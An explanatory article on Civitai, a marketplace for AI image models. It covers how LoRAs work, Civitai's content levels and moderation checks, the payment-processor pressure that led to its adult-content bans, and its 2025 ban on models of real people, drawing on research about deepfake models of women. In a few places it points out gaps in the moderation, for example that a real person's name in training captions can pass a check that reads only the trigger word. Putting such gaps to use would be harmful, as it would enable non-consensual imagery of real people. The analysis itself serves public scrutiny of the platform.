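# Civitai's Terms of Service and Content Rules for Image Models

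## How Civitai works and how it checks uploads

Civitai is a website where people share AI models that generate images and video. Users train most of these models, starting from openly released systems such as Stable Diffusion, which turns a written description (a prompt) into a picture. Visitors can download a model and run it on their own computer, or pay to use it on the site. Justin Maier founded the company in 2022, and it is based in Boise, Idaho.

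In November 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led a $5.1 million investment that valued Civitai at $20 million, according to Best of AI's *Andreessen Horowitz backs Civitai, a generative AI content marketplace* (2023), a summary of a TechCrunch report. The site then had 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month. The news site 404 Media criticized the investment under the headline *Andreessen Horowitz Invests in Civitai, Which Profits From Nonconsensual AI Porn*, which summed up its earlier investigation. Maier saw the problem as small and complained to the journalist Sharon Goldman that a few bad actors "are making us an easy target" (*I interviewed the founder of Civitai*).

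Later figures are patchy. The site drew 23.2 million visits in April 2024. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) gives 3 million users and 12 to 13 million visitors for November 2024, but these match the 2023 figures, so the year is probably wrong. The company's newest count covers only paying customers. In September 2025, 13,800 people bought its virtual currency, down from 29,500 in April, before the company lost card payments.

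That currency is Buzz, which Civitai sells at 1,000 to the dollar. Users spend it on generating images, training models and posting bounties, which are public requests that pay whoever makes the wanted model or image. They can also earn it by taking part in the site or when others use their models. Since October 2025, the colour of Buzz has limited what it can buy. In *Civitai Green Gets an Upgrade*, Civitai (2025) restricted Blue Buzz, the free kind, to safe-for-work (SFW) images and required Yellow Buzz for all other images. Green Buzz, sold by credit card, worked only on civitai.green, which was then a separate SFW site. Civitai said it made the change partly because people had used free credit to test harmful prompts against the filters.

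Civitai kept its Green and Yellow Buzz after civitai.green closed. It later moved its mature content to a second site, civitai.red, and kept civitai.com for SFW material. Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative* (2026), a competitor's sales page, dates the move to April 2026. By October 2026, contest winners on civitai.com received Green Buzz, while winners on civitai.red chose Green or Yellow, according to the Civitai changelogs collected in Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026).

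### Checkpoints, LoRAs and what a moderator can see

A checkpoint is a complete image-generation model in one file, usually several gigabytes. It holds numbers called weights, arranged in large grids, or matrices. Ordinary retraining to add a new character changes weights throughout the model and produces another file of the same size. Most people on Civitai instead use low-rank adaptation, which takes less computing power, and share the result as a small add-on file called a LoRA.

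Take one weight matrix *W* with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, which makes 1,048,576 numbers. Retraining would add to it a matrix of changes just as large. A LoRA builds that matrix of changes by multiplying two thin ones:

W′ = W + BA

Here *B* has 1,024 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 1,024 columns. Their product is again 1,024 by 1,024, so it can be added to *W*, but the file stores only *B* and *A*, which together contain 2 × 1,024 × 16 = 32,768 numbers, one thirty-second as many as the full matrix. The rank, 16 in this example, limits the number of independent directions in which the LoRA can change the matrix. A small rank is often enough for a face, a costume or a drawing style, because the checkpoint already contains most of what is needed to draw a person. The same reduction applies to every matrix that the LoRA changes.

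Because a LoRA's weights are added to an unchanged checkpoint, users can also scale them by a multiplier or add several LoRAs at once. One LoRA may supply a face and another a sexual act, and no one can tell from either file alone what picture the two will make together.

Making a LoRA takes little skill. In 2023, Civitai was already training models for its users in about an hour, according to *Stable Diffusion Synthetic Media Hub Civitai Raises $5.1M* (2023). Demand is also heavy, with 2,936 of the 4,847 bounties that Ghosh and colleagues collected from October 2023 to January 2025 asking for a LoRA.

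A model is therefore much harder to judge than an image. A moderator can judge an image by looking at it, but looking at the 32,768 numbers doesn't reveal what the model can make. The moderator has to rely on the model's name, tags, description and sample images, all of which the uploader chooses, or run the model and look at the output. Even a test run produces only a few of the pictures the model could make.

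Civitai's control over image generation also depends on where the model runs. In the on-site generator, Civitai receives the prompt, knows which models the user has picked and holds the finished image before the user sees it, so it can step in at any of those points. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes two such controls, which Civitai added in December 2023, on the day 404 Media published an investigation of the site. One blocked prompts that combined a celebrity's name with sexual terms. The other was an embedding, a small learned file that alters what a model draws, meant to prevent sexual images of minors. Neither control applied to people running the same checkpoint on their own computers.

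Civitai cannot recall downloaded files, so its May 2025 ban on models of real people ended its own distribution of them but left copies in use. The site gave uploaders a short period before removing the models, and users organised on Discord to save the files. They then reuploaded them to Hugging Face, a general host for AI models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

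Since 25 September 2026, paying members have been able to load any checkpoint from Civitai's catalogue into the site's generator, if the checkpoint is in the common SafeTensor format and the generator already runs its base model. Some people who run models at home may switch to the generator, where Civitai's filters apply. The change also makes the scan of the finished image more important, because members are no longer limited to checkpoints that are already loaded.

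### The documents that bind an uploader

The main texts are the Terms of Service and the Content Guidelines. When Civitai announced its ban on real-person likenesses, it said it had changed both documents. Since the 2026 split, civitai.com and civitai.red have had separate Terms. On 25 September 2026, Civitai revised several rules on sexual content in civitai.red's Terms only. On 9 October, it added violence against minors to the prohibitions named in both sites' Terms. On civitai.com, the new wording replaced a vague line about "dangerous, harmful or inappropriate situations". After each change, users of the affected sites had to accept the Terms again.

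Some base models have licences that forbid mature content, and civitai.red has marked these "SFW only" in its generator since late October 2026. Creators who exchange Buzz for cash also accept the *Civitai Creator Program – Terms of Service* (Civitai, 2025), which bans fake engagement and selling Buzz outside the site. Creators who break these rules can forfeit their earnings or have their accounts closed.

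For images, the most important classification is the content level. Ghosh and colleagues reproduce Civitai's five levels, which run roughly as follows.

| Level | What it covers | Treated as |
|---|---|---|
| PG | Nothing suggestive | SFW |
| PG-13 | Revealing clothes, violence, light gore | SFW |
| R | Adult themes, partial nudity, graphic violence or death | Mature |
| X | Graphic nudity, adult objects and settings | Mature |
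| XXX | Overtly sexual or disturbing graphic material | Mature |

"Mature" therefore covers gore as well as sex. To see how strict the levels are, Ghosh and colleagues compared them with OpenAI's automated moderation service. They called a bounty mature if any sample image was rated R or higher, and checked whether OpenAI's service had flagged any of its images. The two agreed on 77% of bounties. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and runs from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), was 0.52. When the researchers counted R as safe, agreement rose to 84% and kappa to 0.63, so much of the disagreement was over R-rated images. They concluded that Civitai is more cautious than OpenAI's service. The comparison measures strictness, but it can't show which system was right about a given image because the researchers took Civitai's labels as the standard.

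An image's level determines where it may appear, because civitai.com filters images by level. From 6 November 2026, creators could give a model a different title, description and cover on civitai.com and civitai.red. Civitai checks the civitai.com version for mature content as the creator types and again when they save it. Both listings offer the same files, however, so a tame page on civitai.com can lead to the same download as an explicit page on civitai.red.

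### From word patterns to image scanning

Civitai's blog post *From Regex to Real-Time* (30 November 2025) is the company's fullest account of its checks. At the start of 2025, Civitai's first check on text used regular expressions ("regex"), which are patterns that pick out particular words and combinations of words. They covered 18,000 concepts and their permutations. Prompts also went through OpenAI's moderation service. As a third safeguard, Civitai added its own LoRAs, each a *BA* in the sum above, to the supported base models to keep certain kinds of content from appearing together in one image.

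Civitai called this system "clever but brittle". Each new way around the patterns required a ticket, a patch, a review and a release, and closing the gap took days. Word filters also block harmless text. As late as October 2026, Civitai had to fix a bug that blocked a community contest with a name like "Fukushima", presumably because of its first few letters.

In March 2025 Civitai began scanning generated images with vision-language models, which can classify a picture against a written rule. This moved much of the checking from prompts to the images themselves. An image scan may catch a forbidden picture even if the prompt contains no forbidden words.

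Civitai paired the scanning with software from a company called Moonbounce, which let Civitai's policy staff change rules without waiting for engineers. They wrote each rule in a structured form, tested it on hundreds of images and corrected the errors before releasing it. When payment companies demanded several new content categories in April 2025, Civitai says it had them working in hours instead of the weeks the old system would have taken.

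Testing a rule on a few hundred images will show whether it is badly drafted but will usually miss rare failures. If a rule missed one forbidden image in a thousand, a test on 300 such images would find no misses about three times in four. Civitai responds that every system has blind spots and that fixing them quickly matters more than being accurate at the start. That is reasonable for images on the site, which Civitai can re-rate or delete once it has corrected the rule, but the argument is much weaker for model files, which people may have downloaded by then.

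The next addition, in May 2025, was Knights of New Order, a game in which users rate images and so correct the automatic content levels. Civitai reported millions of ratings a month and used them as reference data for improving the rest of the system. By November the full set of checks consisted of:

- text scanning of prompts, model descriptions, articles, comments and usernames
- classification of both generated and uploaded images
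- detection of celebrities and other identifiable people
- detection of child sexual abuse material in generated and uploaded content, with Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit whose field Civitai also covers in a set of published safety commitments
- the ratings from Knights of New Order

The checks Civitai describes all examine text or images. Civitai doesn't mention running uploaded models to see what they produce. A LoRA with a bland name and harmless samples would therefore first be properly tested when somebody used it in Civitai's generator, and it might never be tested if people only downloaded it.

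The 18,000 concepts, the turnaround in hours, the millions of ratings and the benefit credited to Moonbounce are all Civitai's own claims. The post gives no error rates or count of removed models. The one outside judgement it cites is the payment company Stripe's agreement to process cards for civitai.green, which Civitai attributes to its moderation. But civitai.green is an SFW site with a separate currency, so Stripe's decision is weak evidence about the checks on mature content, where the harder cases are.

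### Changes in autumn 2026

Civitai kept adjusting the system through the following year. From 2 October 2026, users could raise the rating of their own images immediately, for example from PG-13 to R, but requests to lower a rating still went to review. Reviewing only the reductions is sensible, since wrongly lowering a rating exposes an explicit image, which is worse than hiding a harmless one.

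A new version of Knights of New Order followed in November, and it pays players for correct votes. An ordinary Knight earns 100 gold per correct vote, and higher ranks earn up to 50% more. Since 400 gold is worth 1 Buzz, an ordinary Knight needs 4,000 correct votes to earn a dollar's worth of Buzz at its sale price. The most advanced players can earn up to 400,000 gold a day, which is also worth one dollar. At these rates few people will play for the money, but the scheme still gives players a reason to vote the way the game counts as correct. The release notes don't define a correct vote. If it means agreeing with other players, the game will reward conformity in exactly the borderline cases that Civitai wanted people to review.

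In the week to 23 October, Civitai began to refuse any model file that was already live under another creator's name, and to unpublish copies that it found while scanning. Releasebot reproduces the rule but gives no details of how Civitai compares files. Civitai already recognises models by their hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. If the new check relies on hashes, it will catch exact copies but miss a file that someone has altered slightly. The rule protects creators from theft more than it protects anyone from harmful models. As worded, it does not stop someone from uploading a file that Civitai has taken down, because that file is no longer live.

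The other change loosened the checks on LoRA training. Users who train a LoRA on the site upload pictures, usually with captions, and choose a trigger word that will later call up the subject in a prompt. Civitai stopped checking the captions and now checks only the trigger word. A user could therefore put a real person's name in every caption, pick a nonsense word as the trigger and pass the text check. Civitai still rates the pictures' content, but the ratings measure how explicit a picture is, so an ordinary portrait of a real person would pass as PG. By early October, training on a set that included mature images cost non-members Yellow Buzz. A year earlier, Civitai had treated all training as SFW and payable in Blue Buzz.

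Appeals became easier to find in the same week. Civitai replaced the old appeal form with one on its site, added an appeal box to the screen that banned users see, and began linking each model's removal notice to an appeal for that model. Earlier fixes suggest that the process had worked poorly. Until August 2026, removal notices cited a Terms of Service violation without naming the rule, even though the moderator had recorded it. Until September, an appeal could stay pending forever if the image or model had been deleted, and Civitai sometimes deleted images while their appeals were pending. Users get a limited number of free appeals and apparently pay a fee for any more. Civitai now refunds that fee when it closes an appeal because the content is gone.

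Under the Creator Program rules of February 2025, Civitai promises to review creators' disputes over money within five business days. If a creator appeals, a senior administrator must make a final decision within another five. Civitai set no such deadlines when it announced the new form for removed models and banned accounts.

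## Adult content rules and the pressure from payment companies

Civitai has allowed pornography since it opened in November 2022. Maier already knew that people were using Stable Diffusion to make it, and he chose to let visitors control what they saw instead of banning it. Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E 3, two popular image generators, did not allow pornography.

Maier explained the choice in December 2023, in VentureBeat's *Civitai founder champions open source, downplays AI deepfake porn*. He argued that when hobbyists trained models to draw bodies better for pornography, the models also got better at drawing faces, and other users merged them into further models. When Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, retrained its model without nudity, the result "could not render good looking people". This argument supports letting people train models on nude bodies more strongly than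 it supports hosting the pornography they then make.

Civitai's rules in those years forbade sexual images of minors and of real people. But Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, pointed out that users could easily get around the rule on real people by combining two kinds of models that Civitai hosted, those built for pornography and those of celebrities. People had trained many of the pornographic models on pictures taken from Reddit without consent, including pictures amateurs had posted of themselves.

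### How much of the site was adult

The largest count comes from *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, by Wagner and Cetinic (2025) of the University of Zurich. They collected the public records of 40,630,560 images and 231,252 models posted from late November 2022 to December 2024, and calculated the share of each month's images that Civitai had rated above PG.

| Month | Images posted | Rated above PG |
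|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 26,789 | 41% |
| July 2023 | 324,691 | 50% |
| December 2023 | 661,746 | 56% |
| April 2024 | 1,854,660 | 73% |
| July 2024 | 3,518,577 | 81% |
| December 2024 | 5,539,773 | 80% |

Wagner and Cetinic label all images rated above PG "NSFW", including PG-13 images, which may show only revealing clothes or light gore. Civitai treats images rated R or higher as mature. Their share must have been lower than the NSFW share, but the monthly figures don't give it separately.

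The share stayed near half for most of 2023, rose from 56% to 80% between December 2023 and June 2024, and then levelled off. Users posted 72 times as many PG images in December 2024 as in January 2023, but about 400 times as many images above PG.

Civitai rates images partly with automated classifiers, which mislabel pictures of women as explicit more often than pictures of men. In a sample of about 40,000 images, Wagner and Cetinic found roughly six women for every man, so the bias probably inflates all the monthly figures. The bias is less likely to explain why the figures rose, because the proportion of women did not rise during those months.

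Wagner and Cetinic suspect a feedback loop. Users reward popular creators with Buzz and vote models into the on-site generator, and creators copy the tags that seem to attract attention, such as "girl" and "sexy". This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it against the simpler explanation that people who wanted to make pornography came to Civitai because the big commercial generators didn't allow it.

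Maier's company gave a very different figure in the VentureBeat interview, saying that "less than 20%" of posted content was PG-13 or above. It was responding to 404 Media's figure of 60%, which came from a set of 50,000 images. Wagner and Cetinic also count posted material and use the same threshold as Civitai did, but they put the share for that month at 56%. The share was at least 41% in every month of 2023. Some ratings may have changed before the researchers collected them in January 2025, but a great many would have to have changed to explain a gap that large.

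The company may have been counting something other than images. *Open-Source-AI-Generated Images* (Wei et al., 2024) examined 87,042 models and 2.74 million images posted up to mid-December 2023. Tags related to NSFW content appeared on 72% of the images but only 17% of the models. The interview doesn't define "posted content", but if it meant models, under 20% would be about right.

A rule that sorts models into adult and non-adult will miss much of what they produce. Wei and colleagues found that users had made 37% of the NSFW images with models not labelled NSFW, by asking for sexual content in the prompt. Models can also produce nudity when the prompt doesn't request it. When Wagner and Cetinic entered only the word "woman" into the ten most downloaded checkpoints, most of the women in the images were nude, while "man" often produced someone in professional clothes.

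Ghosh and colleagues classed 43% of bounties as mature, even though they counted only those rated R or higher, and 17% had at least one sample image rated XXX. The mature share rose over the 14 months they studied. By the start of 2025, adult material was a large part of what people made on Civitai and of what they offered Buzz for, so a demand to remove it threatened the company's main business.

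### The April 2025 bans and the loss of card payments

OctoML, which managed the servers for Civitai's on-site generator in December 2023, had already tried to limit adult images. After 404 Media reported that OctoML was producing illegal-looking images for Civitai's users, OctoML introduced a filter so strict that it refused the prompt "woman nude". Civitai told its users to complain to OctoML and soon announced that it had found a possible replacement, 404 Media reported. OctoML then ended the relationship, but it was much easier to replace than card payments were.

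Civitai said in an announcement on 13 October 2025 that payment companies had told it in January 2025 to remove all NSFW content or lose the ability to process payments. It stressed that the companies had not asked for better moderation or less NSFW content. The announcement doesn't name the companies or include their account of events.

Civitai kept its adult content but banned parts of it in April 2025. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* lists the new prohibitions:

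- incest
- self-harm
- fetishes involving bodily excretions, including urine, vomit, menstruation and diapers
- firearms pointed at people
- "mind-altered states" such as hypnosis

Civitai also stopped content depicting real people from earning money and made that content harder to find. It began requiring uploaders to attach generation data, the record of the prompt, settings and models used to make an image. This helps moderators because they can't tell which files were used just by looking at the finished picture, as the example of the two LoRAs showed.

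In its public explanation, Civitai cited scrutiny from regulators, legislators and the general public, and said it had to change some things to keep operating. Its later accounts of what the payment companies wanted are hard to reconcile. The October announcement describes a demand to remove everything, while Civitai's November 2025 blog post on moderation describes payment companies asking for several new content categories in April, which sounds like a negotiation over particular kinds of material. Both accounts may be true if different companies wanted different things, or if Civitai offered the April bans as a compromise.

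If it was a compromise, it did not keep card payments available. In May Civitai announced that it would "pause" card payments from Friday 23 May, which would stop users from buying Buzz or starting memberships by card, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. That same week it banned models of real people, which it called "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners", according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

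Civitai sold Buzz through gift cards, cryptocurrency and a peer-to-peer payment service over the summer. The number of buyers fell by 53% between April and September. The loss of card payments must account for much of that drop, since the alternatives are all harder to use. The April and May bans probably drove away some paying users too, but the totals don't show how many.

One Civitai user tried to measure the effect on activity. *Beyond the Peak* (2025) compares the number of images published in the first four days of July with the average for the same days in March through June, and finds a 12% drop. Four days is a short window, and the average includes months before and after the April rules. Still, monthly uploads had grown almost continuously through 2023 and 2024, so even a small drop was a break from that growth.

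Tensor.Art, a similar site where some of Civitai's users might have gone, "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models and, like Civitai, blamed payment processors. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* describes the processors as the "ultimate arbiter" of what is easy to find online.

### Rules that come with a model's licence

Companies that release base models can also restrict adult content. Stability AI changed its acceptable use policy, effective 31 July 2025, to forbid generating sexually explicit content with its models. According to Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025), Civitai removed the affected Stability models from its generator, along with 563 LoRAs, merged models and other derivatives. It also removed all images rated R or higher that users had made with them, fewer than 6,000 in total,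 and gave uploaders seven days to download their copies.

This was a very small change for a site that had received more than four million images above PG in a single month. Civitai said that users had rarely used the 563 derivatives. The policy applied to newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 but not to Stable Diffusion 1.5 or SDXL, the older releases from which most of Civitai's popular checkpoints descend. Extending it to those releases would have removed much of the site's content.

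The derivatives also remained available for download. Civitai was enforcing Stability's rule on its own servers and in its gallery, but only the licence restricted people who ran the models at home.

By 2026 such restrictions had become routine. Ideogram 4.5, an image model added to the generator that autumn, was limited to SFW content. On civitai.red, the "SFW only" badge also appears on add-ons built for base models with licences of this kind. Users can usually switch to another model because a licence affects only one model and its descendants, whereas a payment company can push a site to change its rules for every model at once.

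### Two sites with separate money

Civitai launched civitai.green in August 2025 as a filtered view of its main site. In October, it addressed the card-payment problem by giving civitai.green a separate economy, so that Green Buzz bought by card could not be spent on mature images.

Civitai applied the same separation to creators' earnings. When someone made an image with a creator's LoRA, the creator earned the same color of Buzz, Yellow or Green, that the user had spent. Free Blue Buzz worked on both sites, which is presumably why its use for mature images became a problem. Civitai admitted that the new limit on Blue Buzz would hurt users who made only NSFW images and had never paid, but it called the limit "essential for safely integrating credit card payments" and said the alternative was "no Civitai at all."

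The same announcement promised that civitai.com would remain the "freedom-first" platform. Within about six months, however, mature content moved to civitai.red. TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai* also dates the move to April 2026 and attributes it largely to pressure from mainstream payment processors. Sogni adds that civitai.red accepts only cryptocurrency.

These are weak sources for the reason for the split and the payment methods, since one is a list of alternatives to Civitai and the other is a competitor's advertisement. The changelogs that Releasebot reproduces do confirm the split itself, since by October 2026 civitai.com was blocking mature generations and sending people to civitai.red for some content. The changelogs also mention both cryptocurrency deposits and members who pay by card, but not which site accepts which.

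Users who pay in cryptocurrency permanently lose any deposit below the minimum, a risk that card users don't face. Until a fix in September 2026, Civitai's deposit screen sometimes didn't show the minimum.

Civitai has separated the two sites' payments and presentation, but they still share one catalogue of models. Even when a creator writes a separate listing for each site, both pages show the same reviews and download count. A LoRA that became popular through explicit use on civitai.red therefore shows those downloads on civitai.com too.

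The split also allowed different rules for the two sites, and in September 2026 Civitai loosened those of civitai.red. It lifted an April 2025 ban on sexual content in a mind-altered state, but still forbids drugs in sexual content and non-consent. It now bans depictions of flatulence only in sexual content. The ban on incest now covers "human and humanoid" characters, which includes elves and androids but seems to exclude animals and other non-humanoid figures.

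Civitai gave no reason for these changes in its changelog. Civitai.red may no longer depend on the payment companies whose demands produced the April list, which would let Civitai drop the rules it never wanted. But most of the list survives, including the core of the incest ban. Another possible reason for removing the hypnosis rule is that it was hard to apply and largely repeated the ban on non-consent.

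### Who should set the rules

Creators who object to the payment companies' role point out that most of this material is legal. A drawing of an invented adult in a diaper has no victim, and no legislature or court told Civitai to remove it. The demand came from companies that users had not chosen and could not appeal to, and Civitai says no improvement in moderation would have satisfied them. Civitai wants to respond with software that would let communities run their own versions of the site under their own rules, so that a "payment processor, a government, or any other gatekeeper" cannot shut them all down.

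That last ambition goes further than the complaint about payments, because it would also put communities out of reach of governments, including those acting against sexual images of real people made without their consent. Civitai has a stake in the argument, since the demand nearly ended its business. Neither point addresses the objection from creators who make legal pictures of fictional adults, and the timing of the bans supports them. Civitai banned diapers and hypnosis in April but hosted models of real people until May. If preventing harm to real people had been the priority, Civitai would have banned those models first.

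Critics reply that Civitai had more than two years to act on its own and did little until outsiders forced it. It added its December 2023 filters on the day 404 Media published an investigation, and it removed models of real people in the week that a prospective payment partner required it. Wagner and Cetinic note that Civitai presented the removal mainly as compliance with regulation, not as an ethical decision. They also argue that Civitai encouraged people to make such models, and helped normalize them, by running a "celebrity-creator leaderboard".

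There is strong evidence that outside pressure led Civitai to change, but weaker evidence that only payment companies could have made it do so. Journalists, suppliers and new laws were pushing Civitai in the same direction, and Civitai itself cited regulation in the United States and Europe. Still, the payment companies got a result on models of real people that Civitai's own rules had not. Civitai had banned sexual images of real people since at least 2023 while hosting thousands of models that could make them.

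## Rules on depicting real people

Civitai has had three successive rules on real people. Until April 2025, users could publish models and images of real adults as long as the images were SFW and nobody used them commercially. Civitai then left this material online but stopped it from earning money and made it harder to find. On 22 May 2025, Civitai banned the material regardless of rating. All three versions forbade sexual images of real people.

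### The first rule and its gap

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examined the first rule as it stood around the end of 2024. Civitai's policy recognised a right to one's own likeness and prohibited showing real people in "any mature or suggestive context", with examples of forbidden clothing, poses and body parts. These restrictions applied to images visible to visitors, such as the samples on a model's page. The policy did not clearly forbid hosting a model of someone who had never agreed to it. If the samples for a LoRA of an actress followed the restrictions, its uploader had broken no rule, whatever people did with the file after downloading it. Hawkins and colleagues write in their abstract that such models violated the hosting sites' terms. In their closer reading of Civitai's policy, they conclude that the models violated its intent, though not its wording.

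The rule separated SFW from mature material, a distinction that works for pictures but not for a model of a face, because the same file can produce a PG portrait or a pornographic one. 404 Media had been reporting on the results since 2023, beginning with *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale*. Its reporter followed online groups that shared links to Civitai's models of YouTubers, Twitch streamers and barely known Instagram users. Members made the sexual images on their own computers or rented ones and posted them on other sites, where Civitai's rules didn't apply.

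Anyone shown in a model could ask Civitai to remove it, but they first had to know it existed. When Civitai introduced bounties in late 2023, 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* found one for a private person with no significant presence online. The reporter also spoke to an Instagram influencer who was the subject of another bounty and who said, "I don't know what measures I could take."

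### How many models, and of whom

Hawkins and colleagues collected records of every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". By December 2024 there were 34,439 such models, with a total of 14.9 million downloads. They account for nearly all of the almost 35,000 deepfake models in the study's headline total.

The finding that 96% of the models depict women comes from a smaller set. The researchers searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with Stable Diffusion or Flux (a popular image model released in August 2024) in their names. They excluded rarely used models and judged the remaining 15,349 by their names and descriptions. About 2,080 depicted identifiable people. Similarly, among the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models in the larger set, 97 depicted women, one a man and two mixed groups.

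People did not have to be famous to be depicted. More than 1,100 of the "Celebrity" models also had an Instagram tag, and one woman shown had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

The study doesn't show how many of these models people used for pornography. For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no images and relied on what uploaders had written. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" but only 0.1% "nsfw". The "nsfw" figure is a poor guide to intent, because using that tag on a real person's model would have risked its removal. Some uploaders were more open in their descriptions, and one explained that explicit training pictures had biased the model towards explicit results. Download counts are just as hard to interpret, because someone who downloads a model may never use it or may make thousands of images with it.

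About 18% of the Civitai models in the hand-checked set depicted real people, compared with 4% on Hugging Face, which had a stricter rule about consent. These percentages aren't directly comparable and don't show whether the rule made the difference, because the researchers included only LoRAs from Civitai, and people who make models of faces mostly make LoRAs.

Hawkins and colleagues found that half of the 2,804 people who had posted a "Celebrity" model had posted only one. The other half had posted 96% of the models, and a single user had posted 975. Hawkins and colleagues suggested banning such users and asking for evidence of consent before hosting a model of anyone.

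### What people offered to pay for

Ghosh and colleagues studied demand by examining 4,847 bounties, of which 323, or about one in fifteen, were requests for depictions of real people. Of these requests, 290 were for women, 32 for men and one for a non-binary person. Actors were the largest group by profession, followed by influencers and adult performers.

The researchers used a language model to pick out likely cases and then checked each one by hand. This removed 23 false alarms but could not recover requests that the model had missed. The model was most likely to miss requests for sexual material, because it would not process very explicit images and the researchers therefore gave it only the title and description of mature bounties. It would probably have missed a mature bounty if the user attached photographs of a person without naming them. Both the total of 323 and the 24 of those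 that the researchers classed as mature are best read as minimums.

On some bounty pages, Civitai displayed a notice that only SFW images and non-commercial use were allowed and that the person depicted, or a lawyer, could ask for the page's removal. The non-commercial restriction seemed inconsistent with the page's offer of payment. The notice appeared on 85.6% of the 299 SFW requests for real people and on 58.3% of the 24 mature ones.

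Those percentages make the problem with mature requests look larger than it was. The notice was missing from ten mature requests, compared with 43 SFW ones. With only 24 mature requests, each one moves the percentage by about four points, and the true share carrying the notice could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 76%. Still, the gap between the two groups is probably not due to chance. If Civitai had overlooked mature requests at the same rate as SFW ones, about three or four would have lacked the notice, and there would have been less than a 1% chance of ten or more. But ten bounties can't show why the gap exists. Civitai hasn't published how it assigns the notice. It may use software or rely on requesters to admit that the subject is real, which people asking for sexual images have more reason to hide.

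The other 14 mature requests may be more informative, because Civitai displayed its rule against mature images on pages that already contained them. These requests carried the notice, so Civitai's system had marked them as involving a real person, and each had at least one sample image rated R or higher.

Ghosh and colleagues also found four bounties whose requesters claimed consent. Three requesters said they were the subject. The fourth said the pictures showed his wife, but only after other users had questioned the request. Civitai had no procedure for verifying these claims, and the wife had no way to confirm or deny the fourth.

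### The ban and Civitai's reasons for it

The April 2025 restrictions targeted the earnings and visibility of models depicting real people. Restricting earnings probably had little effect. Hawkins and colleagues found that the "Celebrity" models had received almost 1.5 million Buzz in tips, worth about $1,500, or four cents per model. Creators could also earn money in other ways, but few can have made a living from these models.

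Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) replaced those restrictions with the ban a few weeks later. The ban applies to celebrities, influencers and private individuals, "regardless of context or rating". It also covers fictional characters who look like the actor who played them (the announcement's example is Harrison Ford's Indiana Jones). There is no exception for people who want a model of themselves.

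Civitai attributed the removal to a demand from prospective payment partners and to new laws in the United States and Europe with which, it said, "we have to comply". The timing suggests that the payment partners' demand was the more pressing reason. Civitai said it had to finish the removal that same week to prepare for their service. President Trump had signed the American law, the Take It Down Act, on 19 May, three days before the announcement, and the Act gave platforms a year to set up the required removal process.

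The Act is also much narrower than the ban. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic ones made with AI. A platform that receives a valid request from the person shown must take the image down within 48 hours. That duty has applied since May 2026, and other sites have written it into their rules. *New Policy* (2026), from the creator subscription platform Fanvue, commits the platform to removal within 48 hours and reasonable steps against copies and re-uploads. The Act doesn't cover a PG picture of Indiana Jones, and it doesn't obviously cover a LoRA either, since a file of weights is not an image of anybody.

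For depictions of real people, the European Union's AI Act deals mainly with labelling. Companies that provide image generators must mark the output so that others can recognise it as synthetic, and people who publish deepfakes must generally disclose that they are artificial. When Civitai cited the Act, these duties were not due to apply until August 2026. The Act is unlikely to require hosts to delete all deepfakes, since there would then be little reason to require labels.

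So neither law required Civitai to remove non-sexual likenesses, in 2025 or since. By July 2026 the EU and the United Kingdom were planning to ban "nudify" apps, which make sexual images from ordinary photographs. These bans would apply to the tools themselves, but only to those that make sexual images.

The laws may still have mattered indirectly, if they made payment companies nervous about images of real people. There is also a respectable argument for stricter rules than the law required. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, checked 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the EU and found 138 women and nine men depicted in, or associated with, deepfake pornography. Members in countries with laws against deepfakes were no less exposed. Shultz blames poor enforcement and the design of the laws, which take effect only after someone has made an image and someone else has found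 it. By then the person who made it may be using a downloaded tool, which takedown requests can't remove.

That is a good reason to stop hosting models of real people, because a host can't allow only the harmless uses of a model. It is a weaker reason to ban finished images. A PG picture of a president in a silly hat stays PG unless somebody edits it, and banning it also removes satire and fan art. Civitai itself defended the value of likeness content before May 2025. The blanket ban on images makes more sense if payment partners wanted it, or if it is easier to apply than a rule with exceptions.

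### After the ban

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* welcomed the announcement and expected all 35,000 models in its researchers' study to disappear. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media, which drew on Wagner and Cetinic's data. New uploads could explain much of the gap between that number and the 35,000 that Hawkins and colleagues counted. Users were adding almost 2,400 "Celebrity" models a month by December 2024, and at that rate they would have added about 12,000 more by late May.

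By July 2025, more than 5,000 of the deleted models, about one in ten, were on Hugging Face, often under names such as "Test model" that hid whom they depicted. The number that survived could be higher, since 404 Media counted copies on only one site and nobody can count those on people's own computers. The volunteers who saved the models may have started with the most popular ones, in which case the tenth on Hugging Face would account for more than a tenth of the use.

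Even so, the ban made things harder for the people it targeted. Civitai removed many models sooner than the volunteers had expected, and one said thousands could not be backed up. A prolific creator complained in a Telegram channel devoted to non-consensual pornography that the removals "really affect me", 404 Media reported.

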